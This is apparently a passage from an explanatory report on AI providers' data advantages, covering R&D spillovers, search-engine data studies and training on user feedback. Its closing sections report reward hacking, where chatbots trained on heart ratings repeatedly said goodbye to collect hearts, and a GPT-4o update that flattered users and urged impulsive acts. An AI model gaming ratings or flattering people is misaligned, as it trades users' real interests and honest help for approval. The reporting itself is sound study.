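Both measures can mix two effects, because firms with similar technology often sell similar products, and a competitor's research may teach a firm something while also taking its customers. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen separated these effects in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), using data on US companies from 1981 to 2001. They measured how similar each pair of firms was in technology and, separately, how much their product markets overlapped. They also used changes in research tax credits to isolate increases in research spending that did not simply reflect better opportunities across a whole field.

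Bloom and his colleagues found that firms became more productive and more valuable when other firms working on similar technologies did more research. Firms lost market value when their product rivals did more research, but these losses were smaller than the gains. They put the return to society from extra research at about 55%, compared with 21% for the firm that paid for it. Brian Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen later extended the data into the 2010s in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (2019). They found no lasting decline in spillovers, and a return to society about four times the private return.

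These results suggest that leaks usually do more good than harm overall, but they do not show whether the same is true between a bank and a model provider. The two barely compete today, so the bank might lose little unless the provider moved into lending or sold the bank's judgement to other banks. Jaffe's measure would probably miss the flow of knowledge from bank to provider entirely, because banks do not patent most of what their credit analysts know.

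### AI workers and AI patents

Employees who change jobs also carry tacit knowledge between firms. In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) used keywords in job titles and descriptions to identify about 1.2 million AI specialists in about 460 million US job records from 2010 to 2023, and traced their moves among more than 16,000 companies. They measured how exposed each hiring firm was to other firms' AI expertise. If a bank hires four specialists, three from a company where 2% of the staff work on AI and one from a company where 10% do, its exposure is the average, 4%.

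Wang and colleagues estimated the effect of this exposure on the sales of 3,502 public companies, allowing for their materials, capital and labour. A firm with 10% more exposure sold about 0.05% more from the same inputs. This is smaller than earlier estimates for information technology (IT) workers in general. Wang and colleagues claim that AI spillovers are two to three times larger, but only after adjusting for the share of the workforce in each group, which is about 0.2% for AI specialists and 2% for IT workers.

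The main estimates compare firms within an industry rather than tracking each firm over time, so they may also reflect good companies finding it easier to hire from leading AI employers. To address this, Wang and colleagues used differences between states in how strictly courts enforce non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining competitors. They also used hiring by the firms that had supplied the workers. Both methods again gave a positive effect, but the estimates were so much larger than the main ones that Wang and colleagues drew conclusions only about the effect's direction.

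The study also reports that the benefits come mainly from hiring from "flat" organisations and those that experiment a lot. The flatness result is hard to interpret because the study defines flatness as the number of employees divided by the number of levels in the hierarchy, counting at most twelve levels. A very large company can therefore look flat just because it has many employees.

A provider can hire people who know lending, but its own engineers can also take its methods to a rival. The study supports the view that rivals can obtain some of a leader's knowledge without its data, which would weaken any lead built on customers' corrections. It cannot show how much of that knowledge came from customers.

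In *AI-Absorbing Innovation*, Morse and Nain (2026) used patent citations to trace the spread of AI knowledge to other industries. One example is a surgical device that magnifies the operating area and builds on earlier facial recognition patents. Of 6.7 million US patents granted outside information technology between 1979 and 2024, about 300,000 cited an AI patent. By the end of the period, such patents made up roughly 10% of the non-IT patents granted to US firms.

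Morse and Nain estimate that patents drawing on AI are worth about 0.4% more than comparable ones. Firms that produce more of them also grow faster. A one-standard-deviation increase was associated with 0.23% more employment a year over five years. Sales and profits grew too, but productivity did not. The pattern held when Morse and Nain compared only innovative firms, and when they used the number of AI patents from nearby universities and federal laboratories to predict which firms would draw on AI.

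Here knowledge flows from AI developers to their customers' industries, the reverse of what Nadella and Karp fear. It also seems most useful when combined with expertise the receiving firm already has, since citing an AI patent added nothing to the value of patents within information technology. But patents describe published inventions, so a firm may cite an AI patent without ever using a provider's model, or use a model every day without patenting anything.

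### Suppliers and consultants as carriers

Companies have long bought advice and software from suppliers that also serve their competitors. A consultancy that reorganises lending at one bank will draw on what it learned there when it advises the next. These suppliers are the closest precedent for a shared AI model, because they see many clients' work and can reuse general lessons without passing on any client's documents.

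Wang and colleagues describe how knowledge of how to run earlier business software, such as large systems for accounting or customer records, moved between firms through consultants, manuals and staff who changed jobs. It moved easily because suppliers and large customers had turned it into standard procedures. They argue that knowledge about applying AI depends more on each firm's data and working habits, which would make it harder to carry from one client to another.

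D'Amico, Belitski and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing knowledge spillover of innovation through artificial intelligence*, studied how 14,143 UK firms worked with suppliers, customers, competitors, consultants, universities and public bodies between 2004 and 2020. They found that adopting AI can replace collaboration with some outside partners. If general models have the same effect, model providers may take over part of consultants' role in spreading knowledge. However, the data end before businesses widely used general models, and "AI" then mostly meant narrower systems.

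A provider could spread what it learns much further than a consultancy can. Consultants can serve only a few clients at a time, and their firm loses some of their knowledge when they leave. Once a provider has trained a lesson into its shared model, every customer can use it at once. But consultants can ask the bank's staff why they rejected a memo, and often find out whether the loan went bad. A provider may see only that the analyst deleted a sentence. It learns more when its own engineers work at the bank, which makes that part of its business much more like consulting.

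None of these studies measures how much knowledge flows from customers to model providers. Patents and job records do not capture corrections to memos, and a survey of collaboration does not show what a supplier later did with what it learned. Cohen and Levinthal came closest, with a survey question about how much the users of an industry's products contributed to its technical progress. Firms consistently spent more on research in industries where users contributed more, but Cohen and Levinthal suspected that this partly reflected demand for the product.

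The providers hold the records needed for a direct test. A provider could compare how much its models improve at kinds of work where many customers allow training on their data and at kinds where few do. It would also have to account for the other training material it had bought or generated for each kind of work.

### A provider and ten banks

The equation can still show which quantities would matter most. Suppose ten banks each do 10 units of research into lending a year, and a provider does 5. Of each bank's findings, 10% reach the provider and the other banks. Textbooks and other public sources supply another 20 units to everybody. The provider sees many banks' work and owns the machinery for turning examples into a better model, so let its absorptive capacity be 0.8, compared with 0.5 for a bank. (In the original theory θ covers only leaks between competitors. Here it also covers what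 flows from the banks to the provider.)

- provider: 5 + 0.8 × (0.1 × 100 + 20) = 29
- each bank: 10 + 0.5 × (0.1 × 90 + 20) = 24.5

Suppose a bank leaves most of its credit analysis to the model and cuts its own research from 10 units to 2.5. A simple version of Grünfeld's formula sets absorptive capacity at aM / (1 + aM), where M is the firm's own research and a measures how much each unit of it helps the firm learn. With a = 0.1, the bank's capacity falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and its total knowledge from 24.5 to 8.3. Of the 16.2 units it loses, 7.5 are research it no longer does and 8.7 are outside knowledge it can no longer use.

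The table shows what happens when all ten banks change together.

| Situation | Provider's knowledge | Each bank's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Banks do their own research | 29 | 24.5 |
| The same, but contracts stop all flow to the provider | 21 | 24.5 |
| Banks cut research to 2.5 and their capacity falls to 0.2 | 23 | 7.0 |
| The same, but the model gives each bank 20 more units of outside knowledge | 23 | 11.0 |
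| The same, but the model is so easy to learn from that capacity stays at 0.5 | 23 | 23.6 |

With these invented numbers, a strict contract removes only 8 of the provider's 29 units of knowledge, because most of them come from public sources and its own work. When the banks stop doing research, the provider also learns less, but its lead over them grows from 4.5 to 16. A provider can therefore extend its lead over its customers while total knowledge about lending shrinks. The last two rows show that how the banks fare depends heavily on whether they need their own expertise to use what the model offers.

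The equation may exaggerate the benefit of having many customers. Leahy and Neary criticise it because absorptive capacity depends only on the firm's own research and not on how much there is to absorb. A provider with 0.8 would absorb 80% of what reached it from ten banks, and also 80% of what reached it from ten thousand. They discuss an alternative by Morton Kamien and Israel Zang in which usable knowledge is

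(1 − δ) × M^δ × X^(1 − δ)

where M is the firm's own research, X is everyone else's and δ is the difficulty of learning. With δ = 0.5, ten times as much outside knowledge gives the provider only about 3.2 times as much that it can use, unless it also expands its own research. A leader in customers would then gain on its rivals only if it could pay for that expansion as well.

### Do customers lose the ability to judge?

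Lockout is a reason to expect a firm's absorptive capacity to fall if it stops reasoning for itself. Cohen and Levinthal argue that how well people retain knowledge depends on the effort they put into learning it, and an analyst who reads the model's memos puts in less effort than one who writes them. Junior staff may be the most affected, since they would never gain the experience that lets a senior analyst spot the error about winter stock.

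The same theory also gives a reason to doubt it. A firm's own research matters most where outside knowledge is hard to learn and poorly suited to the firm's needs. A model can explain a new accounting rule in plain language and apply it to a particular borrower. If learning becomes that easy, a bank may need less research of its own to keep up. In the extreme case that Cohen and Levinthal mention, where using outside knowledge takes no expertise, a firm's research has no effect on its absorptive capacity. But a bank still needs expertise to judge whether the model's explanation is right, and it cannot get that expertise from the model without trusting the model.

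D'Amico and colleagues conclude that adopting AI can improve a firm's innovation if it complements the firm's own research, which is some indirect evidence that internal expertise remains important. But they did not follow firms that had replaced their research with a model, and neither the patent study nor the job records test for a loss of judgement. A good test would give teams that had delegated their analysis, and similar teams that had not, a problem on which the model was unavailable or wrong. If the delegating teams did worse, and the gap grew over time, the worry about lockout would be well founded.

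### Knowledge that spreads to weaker firms and rival providers

A shared model also distributes knowledge, and weaker firms have the most to learn. *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, a survey by Aghion and Jaravel, describes the same process between countries. In a simple theory it discusses, imitation adds m × (1/a − 1) to a country's growth rate, where a is the country's productivity as a fraction of the leader's and m is how intensively it imitates. If m is 0.1, imitation adds 10 percentage points for a country at half the leader's level and 2.5 for one at 80%. The weaker country catches up unless its m is much lower. If it lacks the skills to use foreign technology and its m is 0.02, it gains only 2 points, and the gap may widen.

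A shared model could narrow or widen the gap between firms because they start with different expertise. A small bank without a specialist in seasonal businesses could get decent advice for the price of a subscription, while a large bank would learn little new. But the large bank might be much better at connecting the model to its records, testing it and noticing its mistakes.

OpenAI's *How frontier firms are pulling ahead*, the first release of its B2B Signals series, shows a widening gap in how much firms use its products. Firms at the 95th percentile of use had the models generate 3.5 times as many tokens, or pieces of text, per worker as typical firms did, up from twice as many in April 2025. They also sent 16 times as many messages per worker to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

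These figures measure use, and OpenAI cautions that tokens do not directly measure business value. The leading group is defined as the firms that use the products most, so its lead in use does not show whether it is pulling ahead in sales or skill. Firms also choose how much to use, and those with more money, better engineers or more work suited to AI probably choose to use more. They might have outgrown the others anyway. OpenAI, which sells the product, presents the gap as a reason to adopt it more deeply. Among types of task, the heaviest users' lead is largest in education and learning, which does not fit easily with the fear of lost judgement. This could mean that they are building their own absorptive capacity, though asking a model to explain something does not prove that anyone learned it.

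The bank may also get back some of what it gives away. Belenzon (2006), in *Knowledge Flow and Sequential Innovation*, distinguished leaks that help the original inventor from leaks that help only others. He used chains of patent citations to see whether an inventor later built on advances that others had made from its work. In his theory, leaked knowledge can raise the inventor's returns if the inventor builds on those advances, but otherwise always lowers them. If an analyst's correction improved the shared model, her bank would get better memos. It would still lose its advantage over other banks, so it would gain overall only if the better memos were worth more than being the only lender that knew about winter stock.

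Customers can also carry knowledge between providers. United Nations University's *The Hidden Technology Transfer in the Age of AI Conversations*, an opinion piece by Tshilidzi Marwala, says that people copy successful prompts and methods from one provider's model to another's and share them online. Marwala argues that this makes it harder for any provider to keep an advantage, but warns that a few companies still control computing power and training data. He gives no data on how much knowledge moves this way. A prompt that works well can help a rival's customers immediately, but it improves the rival's model only if the rival can learn from the exchanges that follow. A rival that manages to distill a provider's model gains more knowledge than it would from copied prompts.

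## Evidence from web search on the value of usage data

Web search is the best-measured case of a product that learns from its users. A user's click indicates which result looked most useful. If most people who search for "spring bulbs wholesale" skip the first result and choose the third, the search engine can move the third result up for the next person. The engine logs the queries, results and clicks, so researchers can see how results improve as data accumulates. Google had about 90% of web searches worldwide in 2024, and economists have long disagreed about whether its data explains that share.

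*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) measures both parts of the data flywheel for Google and Microsoft's Bing in US desktop search: the extent to which more data improves results, and the extent to which better results attract users.

### An experiment with Google's users

In spring 2024, 2,354 members of an online survey panel installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for the study. The final analysis covers 1,461 of them, of whom 96% mainly used Google. Allcott and colleagues divided the Google users at random into four groups:

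- The control group only received instructions for changing browser bookmarks.
- The Active Choice group had to say which search engine they wanted as their default, and then set it.
- The Default Change group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days. Nobody reminded them to switch back.
- The Switch Bonus group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks, after which they had to choose a search engine again.

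Only 1.2% of the Google users in the Active Choice group moved to Bing, so the effort of changing a setting does not explain why most people stay on Google. Experience of Bing mattered much more. When the researchers offered Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58% switched, and a third of those stayed with Bing after the payments ended. In a later survey, 66% of those who had chosen to stay said Bing was better than they had expected. In the Default Change group, 42% of those still using Bing after two months said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort.

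To test whether users respond to quality, the team also made Bing worse for half of the people offered $10. The extension reversed the order of the ordinary results on each page without telling them. Clicks on the top result fell by 15 percentage points and users rated Bing's results less relevant, but Bing's market share among them fell by only about 3.4 points. The true fall in market share could be anywhere from zero to 9 points.

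Allcott and colleagues then used these results to simulate changes to the whole market. If users paid attention, knew how good both engines were and could switch without effort, Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24%. Making Bing the default for two weeks and then asking people to choose would cut Google's share by 15 percentage points. Giving Bing all of Google's data on queries and clicks would leave Google's share unchanged at 88.9%.

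### What ten times the data is worth

Sharing data does so little partly because it would barely improve Bing's results. To estimate the improvement, the team sampled 43,991 queries that had not appeared in Bing's records for a year and followed them for the next year. They measured quality by the click-through rate, here the share of searches in which the user clicks the top result. Because clicks can change for reasons unrelated to learning, such as fading interest in a news story, the team counted only changes they could attribute to Bing putting a different page at the top.

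They fitted this curve to the data:

r = α + β × (n^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

Here r is the click-through rate, n is the number of earlier searches for the same query, α is the starting rate, β scales the value of data, and θ determines how quickly the gains flatten. They estimated β at 0.0056 and θ at 0.946. When θ is 1, the curve is a logarithm, and multiplying the data by λ raises the click-through rate by

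β × ln(λ)

For ten times the data, this comes to 0.0056 × 2.303 = 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points. Twice the data adds 0.4 points, and a hundred times adds 2.6. The 1.3-point gain matches the team's estimate that Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. Because θ is slightly below 1, the fitted curve flattens a little less than a logarithm, and the full formula with the published coefficients gives a gain of about 2.1 points.

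With logarithmic returns, a leader's advantage can last without growing. Suppose one engine receives 1,000 searches a month for some query and its rival receives 100. After a month, the leader's click-through rate is 1.3 points higher. After ten years, the engines have received 120,000 and 12,000 searches, and the gap is still 1.3 points. Each new search raises the leader's click-through rate a tenth as much as it raises the rival's, but the leader gets ten times as many searches. If the rival began to receive half of all new searches, the gap would shrink as the old data became a smaller part of each total.

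A 1.3-point gap would tip the market, as in Prüfer and Schottmüller's theory, only if users cared about it a great deal. With the reversed results, a 15-point fall in clicks lowered Bing's share by 3.4 points. At that rate, a 1.3-point gap would move only about 0.3 points of share among people who had already tried Bing.

Allcott and colleagues warn that their estimate of the value of data rests on strong assumptions and is more speculative than the rest of their study. They based it only on new queries, so they had to extrapolate to popular ones. Their main estimate also ignores what a search engine learns about one query from similar ones, although including this gave similar results.

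A small percentage gain can also close much of the gap between an entrant and established search engines. *Scale Effects in Web Search* (He, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) found that click-through rates for new queries rose by about 2–3% over roughly the first thousand clicks at two large search engines. In the paper's example, an entrant without past data could reach a rate of 60% on rare queries, while established engines reached about 70%. A gain of two or three points would then close 20–30% of the gap.

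### Rare queries

According to He and colleagues, the ideal experiment would hold a query's difficulty fixed and change only the amount of past data, but they thought this was impossible. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, with the help of Cliqz, a small German search engine that emphasised privacy.

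They drew 5,000 queries that German users entered during one week in April 2020, taking 1,000 from each of five popularity bands. Cliqz ran every query with 12 amounts of its past click data, from all of it down to 0.1%, which produced 60,000 sets of results. The team also collected Google's and Bing's results for the same queries. More than 560 people rated results for 493 of the queries on a seven-point scale, without knowing which engine had produced them.

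For common queries, Cliqz's results stopped improving once it used about 20% of its data, and the raters found them about as good as Google's. For rare queries, Cliqz's ratings were much lower and were still rising when it used all its data. Google's results were only slightly worse for rare queries than for common ones. Each rare query appeared about once a week in Cliqz's data, but together they made up 74% of the searches.

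The study's supplement, *How important are user-generated data for search result quality?*, shows that Cliqz returned no results for 250 of the 493 queries when it had 1% of its data, compared with 16 when it had all of it.

However, the team's method of reducing the data may exaggerate the effect. They cut the number of recorded clicks on each page in proportion and rounded down, so at half the data, a page with ten clicks kept five but a page with one click kept none. Removing clicks at random would have preserved about half of the single clicks. Rare queries depend heavily on pages with very few clicks, so rounding down affects them most. Klein and colleagues consider their estimates conservative for other reasons, mainly that an engine with less data would also have trained a worse algorithm.

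The comparison with Google avoids the rounding problem but cannot separate the effect of data from that of Google's other advantages, such as its algorithm and its index of web pages. The experiment also could not show whether Cliqz would have matched Google with Google's data. Cliqz announced that it was closing two days after the experiment.

### Personal histories, shorter retention and sales forecasts

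The data a search engine collects on individual users can also affect how much it learns from everyone else. *Complementarities in learning from data* (Schäfer and Sapi, 2023) studied this at Yahoo. Its 2019 draft, *Data Network Effects*, describes logs of about 80 million searches by 29 million users over 32 days in 2010. Results for a keyword improved as more people searched for it, and they improved faster when Yahoo had more data on those people's earlier searches. For example, a click after a search for "jaguar" is easier to interpret if the engine has data on whether the user usually reads about cars or animals.

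A later version, *Learning from Data and Network Effects* (2020), concluded that a search engine with longer user histories might improve faster than an equally efficient rival with as many users. In Hagiu and Wright's terms, within-user learning speeds up across-user learning. If the same holds for model providers, counting a provider's customers would understate the advantage it gains from long usage histories.

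Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, found no sign that search engines got worse when they kept personal data for less time. Under pressure from a European advisory group, Yahoo cut its retention period from 13 months to 3 in December 2008, and Bing cut its own from 18 months to 6 in January 2010. If their results had become less accurate, more users should have gone on to another search page to try again, but data on British users showed no significant increase.

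This is a weak test. The margin of error for Yahoo was wide enough to include a rise of about a quarter in repeat searches. The new policies mostly removed identifying details, such as internet addresses, and did not delete the searches themselves. Google did not change its policy, so the study doesn't cover the largest collection of data. Chiou and Tucker suggest old data may be of little use in search because many people want recent news. Knowledge about how garden centres manage their stock would probably stay useful longer.

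*The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (2019), by Patrick Bajari and colleagues, examined Amazon's sales forecasts. According to Schaefer and Sapi, it found that lengthening a product's sales record improved the forecasts by diminishing amounts, and that data on other products in the same category made no noticeable difference. Search engines seem better at learning from related cases. A study by He and colleagues used clicks to group 1.1 billion rare queries by what people were looking for, and found only about a tenth as many distinct purposes. More data allowed them to link more rare queries to common ones.

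### An entrant that relied on the leader

A smaller firm can sometimes use what the market leader has learned without having its data. Lei, Chen and Sen (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, worked with a large Chinese technology company that had recently added search to its mobile app. The app suggested queries as users typed, and it got some of these suggestions from the leading search engine through an API. As with distillation, the company got the leader's outputs but not the data behind them. In a 108-day experiment with 2.3 million users, the researchers removed the leader's suggestions for a randomly chosen group.

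Clicks on suggestions in that group fell by 4.6% on average. The loss shrank from 8–9% in the first three weeks to about 4% in the last three or four, and it was smaller for queries on which the company had collected more data of its own. Lei and colleagues take this as suggestive evidence that relying on the leader had slowed the company's own learning. The company recovered about half of the initial loss within four months, but it had roughly 100 million monthly users to learn from, so a new firm with few users would probably take much longer.

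### Why the results differ

The findings on Bing and Cliqz seem to conflict because Bing already had plenty of data for most searches and Cliqz did not. The logarithmic version of Allcott and colleagues' curve fits both situations. The table shows how much 100 more searches for a query would add to the click-through rate according to that curve.

| Earlier searches for the query | Gain from 100 more searches, in percentage points |
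|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.006 |

More data does little to improve results for a query that a search engine has already seen thousands of times, but people keep entering queries that it has hardly seen. How common these are depends partly on the engine's size, because a query that a small engine sees once a month may reach a large one every hour. In Cliqz's data, about three quarters of searches were for queries that appeared roughly once a week. At Bing, 39% of searches were for queries that it saw fewer than 100 times in a year.

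A lack of data may therefore be a bigger obstacle for newcomers than for established rivals. Cliqz fell far behind Google on rare queries, while Bing stayed fairly close with a small fraction of Google's users. Differences in usage data may likewise matter less among large AI providers with many millions of users than between those providers and a new one.

Klein and colleagues conclude that data sharing is necessary for competition in search but probably not sufficient. A US court has since ordered Google to share some of its data. Allcott and colleagues expect data sharing to have almost no effect on market shares. Both could be right, because a small engine might produce much better results without attracting many users. Klein and colleagues also note that Google's share barely changed after Microsoft built ChatGPT into Bing in February 2023, and they suggest this as a test of whether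 algorithms matter more than data. But Allcott and colleagues' experiment suggests that the share may have barely changed because most Google users never try Bing and so would not notice if it improved.

### From clicks to corrections

The bank analyst's correction contains far more information than a click. A click picks one page from a short list, and a search engine may need many clicks to learn that one page is better than another. The analyst's edit identifies the mistake, supplies better text and gives the reason. One edit could replace many clicks, so the number of searches a search engine needs is a poor guide to the number of corrections a model provider needs.

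Corrections are also much rarer than clicks, and the same case seldom comes up twice. When a search engine gets a familiar query, it can show the page that satisfied earlier users. A provider can't reuse the garden-centre memo for a toy maker, so its model has to learn something more general about seasonal businesses. If models are good at this, a leader's corrections will help with many new cases, but a rival will also need fewer corrections to catch up. The older evidence is mixed: learning from related cases helped search engines but not Amazon's forecasts.

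Corrections are also harder to score. A search engine can try a new ranking and quickly see whether people click on different results. Even those clicks are noisy, as He and colleagues note, but a bank may not know for years whether a loan was sound. The analyst could be wrong, so a provider might have to pay credit experts to check her corrections. The provider and its rivals could also pay such experts to write new examples. A small search engine would find it much harder to buy a substitute for clicks on millions of rare queries.

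Contracts also prevent AI providers from learning from many of the most useful corrections. Search engines routinely log their users' clicks, but the main AI providers' default terms exclude training on business customers' content, which probably contains most of the equivalents of rare queries.

Evidence from search may understate the flywheel for AI models in one respect, because search users respond so little to quality. A poor search result wastes a few seconds, while a bank that relies on a bad memo could lose the whole loan. Banks also pay for their models, so they have good reason to test the alternatives. If they quickly move their work to whichever model is best, a small improvement could bring a model provider much more new usage than it would bring a search engine.

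A provider could test the value of corrections by adapting the Cliqz experiment. It would train copies of the same model on 1%, 10% and 100% of the corrections it is allowed to use. Credit experts would grade memos from each copy without knowing which copy wrote them, scoring memos on common and unusual loans separately. If the grades for memos on unusual loans were still rising at 100%, a provider with more customers could expect to keep an advantage on those loans, unless its rivals could buy or generate equally good examples.

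## Training experiments with user feedback and expert corrections

Researchers can test whether correcting some of a model's answers improves its other answers by training it on usage data and measuring the change. In most of these experiments, users' prompts provide training tasks, and their ratings, complaints and edits provide judgements of the model's work. A provider's rivals may find either the tasks or the judgements much easier to replace.

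### Customers' prompts and hired judges

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, used customers for tasks and contractors for judgements. Its starting point, GPT-3, had learned to continue text from the internet and often failed to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps that OpenAI took to improve it:

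1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 of these examples.
2. The contractors ranked several answers to each of 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer.
3. OpenAI then applied reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts, with the reward model scoring the answers.

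Most of the prompts, including all of those in the last step, came from customers. They had typed them into the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, where OpenAI repeatedly notified them that it might train on their data. OpenAI did not use prompts from customers' live products.

The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. To see whether public data would have done as well, OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. The model from the first step alone beat both of the resulting models in at least 70% of comparisons, despite its much smaller training set. Ouyang and colleagues think the public collections did worse because they consisted largely of tasks that software can grade easily, such as classifying text and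 answering short questions. Those tasks made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

OpenAI had therefore learned something from its customers that public data did not show. But the public collections lacked both the customers' prompts and the contractors' answers, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed. The test prompts also came from OpenAI's customers, which favoured the model that had trained on similar ones. OpenAI did not need usage data to begin. For the first version, contractors made up the prompts, basing some of them on what people had written when applying to join the waiting list.

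What people ask AI models has since become more widely known. WildChat, a public dataset that anyone can train on, contains more than a million conversations with ChatGPT.

### What a follow-up message teaches

Users often tell a chatbot what was wrong with its last answer. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, classified the messages in WildChat and found that 26.5% retried an earlier request and included some feedback. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. The team, mostly from Meta, used these conversations to train a small open-weight Llama model in two ways.

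In the first method, the model rewrites an answer after reading the user's complaint about it. Software discards any rewrite that a reward model scores below the original, and training teaches the model to prefer the remaining rewrites. For the bank, the original would be the draft that blamed weak sales, and the rewrite would treat winter stock as normal.

The second method also works when the user gave no feedback. The model writes 64 answers to a prompt, and a reward model picks the best and worst using a summary of what the user seemed to like in earlier conversations. Training then favours the best answer over the worst.

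Jin and colleagues also trained versions without the feedback or the personal summaries. The table gives the scores in percent. For the first column, an OpenAI model judged whether each of 100 WildChat users would prefer the new answer to the one ChatGPT had originally given. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are standard tests of how well models follow instructions.

| Training | Real users' conversations | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
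|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Rewrites without the user's feedback | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites with the user's feedback | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Best of 64 answers, no personal summary | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Best of 64 answers, with personal summary | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

Rewriting without users' feedback on the answers produced most of the improvement. On real users' conversations, it gained 13.8 points, and adding the feedback gained another 5.7. On the standard tests, feedback added about one point. Personal summaries also helped with real users but made almost no difference elsewhere. Every version used the users' prompts, so the study does not show how much the prompts contributed.

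Most raw feedback was also of little use until software had filtered it. The rewrites improved the score on real users' conversations by 23.4 points with the filter, but only 2.5 without it. The model also improved more when trained on conversations from 1,268 people than on the same amount of data from 10. A provider with a wider variety of users therefore has some advantage, although even a small provider could find 1,268 users. The model's average score on four mathematics and science tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, but that experiment used simulated users.

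Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to learn from follow-up messages without a separate reward model. Their method shows the model the user's next message and recalculates how likely the model would have been to choose each word of its original answer. The training signal for word i is

A_i = log [ P(word i, given the conversation and the follow-up) / P(word i, given the conversation alone) ]

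Training makes words with a positive A more likely in similar situations and words with a negative A less likely. Suppose the model gave the word "weak" a probability of 0.4 when it drafted the bank's memo, but only 0.1 after reading the analyst's correction. A is then log(0.1/0.4), or about −1.4, so training makes the word less likely in similar memos. If she had changed the subject instead, the probabilities would hardly have changed and the model would have learned almost nothing. The researchers call this self-distillation because the model learns from a better-informed version of itself.

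Researchers trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that another group had selected for signs of feedback. The gains were mostly modest. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval and from 62.5% to 63.3% on a knowledge test. A smaller Qwen model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding prompts. When the team used randomly chosen conversations instead, Qwen3-8B gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval rather than 2.6, and its score on the hard prompts fell slightly below its starting point.

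The complaints in these conversations were about OpenAI's models, but they improved models from other developers. A company that obtains feedback about a rival's product can therefore use it to improve its own. Larger models might gain more, since Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the method works best when a model can reliably interpret the user's follow-up.

The same method can also teach a model one person's tastes. With a simulated user who wanted short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. If real customers' preferences are as easy to learn, this learning does little to deter customers from switching providers. A new provider could learn within weeks how the credit committee likes its memos, though it might take much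 longer to learn how the bank judges risk.

### Ratings that reward the wrong thing

Clicking a heart or a thumb takes less effort than writing a complaint, so ratings are easy to collect in large numbers. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested such ratings on Meta's chatbot. Users can mark a response there with a heart, and did so for about one message in a thousand.

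The team trained a reward model to predict whether a response would receive a heart, using a million examples, a tenth of which had hearts. They combined it with existing reward models for helpfulness and safety, and trained three versions of a Llama model, giving hearts no weight, a small weight or a larger weight. Then they randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

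| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

With the largest gain, users left 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The models became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship advice and companionship. People often leave a heart when they say goodbye, so the models also learned to end conversations. The version with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye again and again to users who had typed something unclear. This is called reward hacking, which means that a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. The smaller gain is less certain than it looks, because the team calculated the margin of error as if every prompt came from a different person.

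Hearts were more clearly useful for testing. Han and colleagues used the reward model to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot, and the scores had a 0.95 correlation with changes in the number of hearts users gave them. A provider with enough users can therefore predict how people will react to a new model before releasing it. This is an advantage even if the provider never trains the chatbot itself on the ratings.

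Predicting what users will like does not guarantee a better product, as OpenAI found in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, made it flatter users, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse.

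A few of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI sided with the users. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

More ratings of the same kind would not have prevented this, because people were rating how much they liked an answer. An analyst might well give a thumbs-up to a memo that agrees with her when both she and the model are wrong. Her edit about the garden centres is more useful because it contains a claim that someone can check. OpenAI still considers ratings helpful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

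### Programmers' edits

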